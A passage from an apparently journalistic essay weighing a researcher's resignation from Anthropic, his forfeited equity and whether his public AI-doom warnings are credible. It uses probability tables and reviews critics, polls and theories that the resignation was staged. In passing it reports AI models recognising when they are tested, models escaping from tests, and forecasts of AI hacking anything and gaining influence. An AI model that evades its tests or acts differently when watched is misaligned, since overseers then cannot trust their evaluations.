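It was 50% before they quit, so this is a large change. But suppose the loss is small beside the researchers' other wealth and the jobs they could get elsewhere. The self-interested ones would then mind it less, and perhaps 20% of them would quit, which is 100 people. The probability becomes

150 ÷ (150 + 100) = 60%.

In the first case sincere people are six times as likely to quit as self-interested ones, and in the second they are only one and a half times as likely. That ratio determines how far a reader should move, and the reader's earlier opinion determines where they end up:

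| Probability of sincerity before the news | After it, if 5% of self-interested warners would quit | After it, if 20% would quit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 27% |
| 50% | 86% | 60% |
| 90% | 98% | 93% |

A reader who already trusted Coxon learns little in either case. A sceptic who started at 20% should change their mind in the first case but not in the second.

Nobody knows which case is closer to Coxon's, mainly because he has not said how much OpenAI stock he owns or how many Anthropic shares he would have received. For a rough sense of scale, *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) in July profiled Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months with $700,000 of equity. A short stay at a leading lab can therefore be worth a lot of money, but someone with several million dollars of older shares might still give it up without much pain.

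A statement can also cost the speaker money if investors believe it and the shares he holds lose value. Ho took that risk. He thinks the AI labs are tremendously overvalued, and he said so while he still held his shares. Coxon ran a similar risk when he criticised OpenAI.

People also leave new jobs for ordinary reasons, such as a bad manager or a dull project, and someone who does might add a warning to make the exit look principled. The more often this happens, the more the example resembles the second case. Coxon told Mills he left because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win was growing. That explanation fits his thread, but it is his own account.

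In the first case, 350 sincere researchers and 475 self-interested ones stay in their jobs, so someone who warns of doom and stays is still 42% likely to be sincere. Staying is only slight evidence of insincerity, because most sincere people also stay. Coxon's sacrifice therefore gives critics little reason to doubt Hubinger or others who agreed with him and kept their jobs.

### What the loss can answer

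Coxon had no Anthropic shares to talk up, which is an argument in his favour that does not depend on signals. This would be just as true if Anthropic had dismissed him in his fourth month, so it is not evidence about his character.

The argument from sacrifice is broader and less certain. It uses his willingness to lose money as evidence of his character, and so of whether he was telling the truth about his colleagues. This is the argument that works well at 5% and poorly at 20%.

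Neither argument answers the claim that doom warnings benefit AI companies. An investor who reads that AI will soon be able to hack anything may think better of Anthropic whether or not the writer owns its shares. If the lost equity makes Coxon more believable, it could make his warning a more effective advertisement. Gary Marcus made the benefit claim while accepting that many people at the labs believe what Coxon described. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he argued that a decade of doom talk had made the leading AI companies richer, and that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" after every alarm. His argument doesn't depend on whether Coxon kept his shares, but he didn't show that the alarms caused the investments.

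The loss is also no direct evidence that AI will kill anyone. The 86% chance that Coxon is sincere is only the chance that he believes his warning, and people can give up a lot for a belief that is wrong. His belief is some evidence for the warning if he knows more than his readers do. But other well-informed people who seem equally sincere disagree with him, and comparing what each of them gave up would be an odd way to decide who is right.

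### Fame, work and a cause

Coxon gained publicity by resigning. Gizmodo reported, with some irony, that he had his own Wikipedia article by the day after the thread, and that his media tour had begun. Within days he had talked to Time, Wired and the television presenter Anderson Cooper. By 17 September, a Hindustan Times profile, *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026), had called him "the Face of AI Safety" in its headline. Gizmodo's irony was about his motives, and the lost shares don't settle that question, because an ambitious person might willingly give up two months of equity for this much attention.

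But a reward can only motivate someone who expects it. Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior and better-credentialed people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. None of them had comparable success. Suppose Coxon valued real fame at $5 million and gave himself a one in fifty chance of it. The prospect would then have been worth $100,000, less than the $500,000 that the hypothetical grant would have paid him for staying until November. He told Wired that his message broke through because of its timing, after a summer in which AI models had repeatedly escaped from tests.

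If Coxon had waited until early November, he could have collected his first shares and then posted the same thread, even closer to Anthropic's first day of trading. His decision not to wait is the best reason to think that the loss supports his credibility. It also fits his forecast that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, nearly 16 months away. Someone who believed that would see two more months of improving the models as an eighth of the time left. Still, a fame-seeker might have feared that somebody else would resign first, or that public alarm would fade.

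His future work gives him a less direct interest in the listings, because philanthropists provide some of the money for AI safety. Four days before the thread, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. By Stan's account, its next $40 billion a year depended on two listings. A person who hopes for a career in AI safety could therefore gain from a successful Anthropic IPO without owning shares. But Coxon's portion of that money would be tiny, and his thread led Sacks to demand a pause in the listing that was supposed to produce it.

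Coxon also wants governments to slow AI down, and campaigners can be sincere and still choose the most frightening evidence they have. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review, a student publication, went further and alleged a premeditated effort by effective altruists to build support for a government-imposed slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members focus on the risks of AI. Wang wrote that people in this network had managed to "instrumentalize" Coxon's resignation, the Hugging Face attack and an open letter that 1,300 lab employees signed in July.

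Much of Wang's evidence consists of connections between people. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave organisational support to the July letter. Wang linked Guidelight's leaders and Encode's funders to effective altruism through past jobs, political donations, a forum account and a 2016 conference talk. These links make it plausible that like-minded people worked together on the letter. They are much weaker evidence that anybody recruited Coxon, because a movement can use a resignation it did not arrange.

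### Whether Anthropic staged the resignation

Some people thought Anthropic itself was behind the thread. The day after it appeared, State of AI reported that sceptics, including some on LinkedIn, found the timing too convenient and suspected "stagecraft" before the listing. The lost shares do little to rebut this suspicion. If Anthropic had staged the thread, it could have privately promised to make up the money, and Coxon's public sacrifice would have made the thread more convincing.

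The timing of Coxon's resignation is less remarkable than it looks, because almost any resignation before his shares vested would have fallen within Anthropic's listing process and looked just as suspicious. That process lasted 171 days, from the draft filing on 1 June to the first trade on 19 November. Coxon joined in about May, and none of his shares would vest until he had been there six months.

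Anthropic also had a lot to lose. According to State of AI, Morgan Stanley was leading the arrangement of a $15 billion credit line for the company from seventeen banks, which were unlikely to welcome a former employee's claim that it was gambling with people's lives. The rules on promoting shares before an IPO added a legal risk. If Anthropic wanted to impress investors with its technology, it would have been far safer to announce a powerful model and publish the test results, as it had in April, than to ask someone to call the company irresponsible or propose a temporary ban on improving its products.

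State of AI offered the simpler explanation that a lab which recruits people who take extinction seriously "will occasionally produce people who act on it." This explanation doesn't require a plan, and it fits Coxon's stated reason for joining.

Coxon did have some help with publicity, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert discussed two days after the thread in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). Coxon had an arrangement with the Wall Street Journal, and Lambert guessed that he had also asked AI safety groups in private chats, perhaps on the morning of the thread, to spread the word. Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day, which made the publicity look even more like a campaign. Lambert called it "opportunistic media coordination" and did not think it was a conspiracy, because nobody involved, including Coxon, seemed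 to know how far the thread would travel.

If Lambert's guess is right, Coxon's helpers were people who want governments to restrain Anthropic, so this coordination counts slightly against the idea that the company directed it. Wang did connect Anthropic to the politics of AI safety. Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, two members of Congress who introduced AI bills on 23 July, had both accepted political donations from the company. The donations are evidence of lobbying, which Anthropic does openly, and the bills came nearly seven weeks before Coxon resigned.

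Lambert also wrote that "fear sells", meaning that frightening stories hold people's attention, though the phrase could easily be mistaken for the marketing charge. He compared years of warnings about AI risk to striking matches on damp ground, which the events of 2026 had dried out. This explains how a thread could spread without a company behind it, but it does not show that the fear sold any AI.

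### What critics judged him on

Mills treated Coxon's equity as important, but few of the others who assessed him in September based their opinion on it. Most asked what evidence he had and how much he could have known.

#### Evidence

Forlini (2026) made the fullest complaint about evidence in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*. She objected that Coxon had not provided screenshots or emails, or identified a project to shut down, a leader who should resign or a law to pass. Without such details, she thought, he was more likely to create anxiety than change. She also quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear."

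The lost shares do not answer Forlini's complaint, because a sacrifice cannot replace missing documents. Her complaint is strongest against Coxon's statement that neither company was acting responsibly, since an accusation about conduct needs examples. It is weaker against his statement that people at the labs fear AI could kill everyone, because several of them confirmed it under their own names within a day. She was also a little hard on his proposals. He did not draft a law in the thread, but he did suggest agreements between labs and a temporary ban on improving models' abilities.

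Karl Bode made a broader objection in *A.I. Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out of Control*, which the blogger Nick Heer quoted with approval (Heer, 2026). Bode wrote that there was "no actual evidence" that software was about to gain full human awareness and start killing people on a huge scale. But Coxon had predicted systems that could hack anything and acquire money and influence, not systems with human awareness, and a program could do those things without being aware. It is fair to ask whether systems will do them on a scale that threatens everyone, and Coxon's thread did little to answer that.

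#### Experience and expertise

Bode also mocked Coxon for having worked at Anthropic "for all of four months". Four months is a short time to learn how Anthropic's leaders make decisions, but Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, mostly at OpenAI. Marcus, a critic of both companies, called it absurd to describe him as an entry-level employee. Marcus also complained of lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, which may have come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile, and of a thread that portrayed Coxon as a Democratic operative without real evidence.

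Leaving Anthropic so early strengthens Coxon's credibility because it meant losing his shares, but weakens it because he had seen less of the company. Witnesses with both long experience and a large forfeited fortune are rare.

Marcus offered the most useful way to sort Coxon's claims, by separating what Coxon could testify to from what was speculative or outside his expertise. In his first reaction, *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) called the thread a disconcerting and "plausible" first-hand view of how the labs think, but he disagreed about timing and thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon.

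Coxon is a good witness on what colleagues told him and on how the models he worked with behaved. He told Mills that models recognising when they are being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs." Anthropic later told investors something similar in its prospectus, which supports his reliability on this kind of detail. He also told Mills that colleagues sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which they used to justify pushing ahead. Someone who only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to call any of the industry's fears excessive.

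Working in pretraining gave Coxon a good view of how quickly models were improving, but his forecast that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 also depends on how AI systems will act and how governments will respond. Marcus also objected that Coxon had not explained how machines would kill every last person, even if they were superintelligent and wanted to take over.

Lambert was sure that Coxon was acting "genuinely and with good intentions", partly because established researchers who knew Coxon had vouched for him. But he doubted the forecasts because he thought that many people at the labs, especially at Anthropic, were out of touch, and that working among people with such "religious energy" distorted anyone's judgement of technical progress. He considered the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, but he took cyberattacks on critical infrastructure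 and biological risks seriously.

Lambert expects AI to speed up AI research less than many insiders do, because people and organisations will still slow the work and models remain weak at some kinds of reasoning. He admits that those insiders have been "right again and again" about AI's capabilities and forecast them better than he could have. Their record is a better reason to listen to Coxon's forecast than his lost shares are, though Lambert is right that past success doesn't guarantee the next prediction.

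### What the public believes

The public seems to take the danger seriously and to distrust the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Because the 73% and 74% add up to 147%, at least 47% of adults must be both concerned and distrustful.

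Neither question measures whether people think the warnings are sincere. Someone may distrust Amodei because they think he is exaggerating or hiding how bad things are. They may also believe he is frightened but not trust him to put safety before profit. The question was also about company leaders, and Coxon had presented himself as their critic.

A Politico poll came a little closer. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the poll showed most Americans believe AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. But people can believe a warning and still suspect the motives of the person who gives it.

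Some of Quinnipiac's results suggest that the public's fears differ from Coxon's. When asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. About 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. Respondents were closer to Coxon on the remedy, with 30% wanting companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety and another 47% wanting them to slow down.

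### Coxon since September

Coxon has kept campaigning. In a discussion about AI with the political scientist Rob Reich at Stanford on 9 November, he told the audience that labs, as financial entities, "only give lip service to slowing down in order to appease their employees". Grayson reported that Coxon thought the labs were afraid of a mass exodus. Coxon also accused Anthropic of going straight for recursive self-improvement.

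Coxon was accusing Anthropic of insincerity two months after vouching for the sincerity of his colleagues there. Both statements can be true, because people can honestly fear AI while their company makes promises it does not intend to keep. Three weeks after the accusation, Anthropic decided to delay its next model, which was more than lip service but less than Coxon wanted.

The talk is further evidence against staging. Anthropic announced its price range the next day, and its shares began trading ten days after the talk. Coxon told the audience that people in AI safety circles had privately discussed whether a coup led by Anthropic against the US government would benefit the world. This is hearsay, but no company would want an accomplice to repeat it that week.

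At Stanford, Coxon also made claims further removed from what he had seen himself. He warned about AI-engineered nanotechnology, and argued that in biological warfare attack is easier than defence, so someone with a weaker model could still harm someone with a better one. These remarks begin to answer Marcus's question about how AI could kill people. But Coxon trained language models for a living and has no special authority on weapons.

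His plan now depends on politics. He told Grayson after the event that people "need to start publicly freaking out more," and thought popular figures could help persuade them. He does not seem to enjoy the work, since he called political activism "kind of cringe." He welcomed the public's hostility to AI but thought most of it was for the wrong reasons, such as climate change.

When Reich asked for career advice, Coxon said that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic before self-improving AI took over the work. "After that, it's all politics for all of us," he said. This advice is strange from someone who left that work because he thought it might kill everyone, unless he meant it mainly as a forecast. Although his thread had a very large audience, he said at the event that he felt he was "still shouting into the wind."
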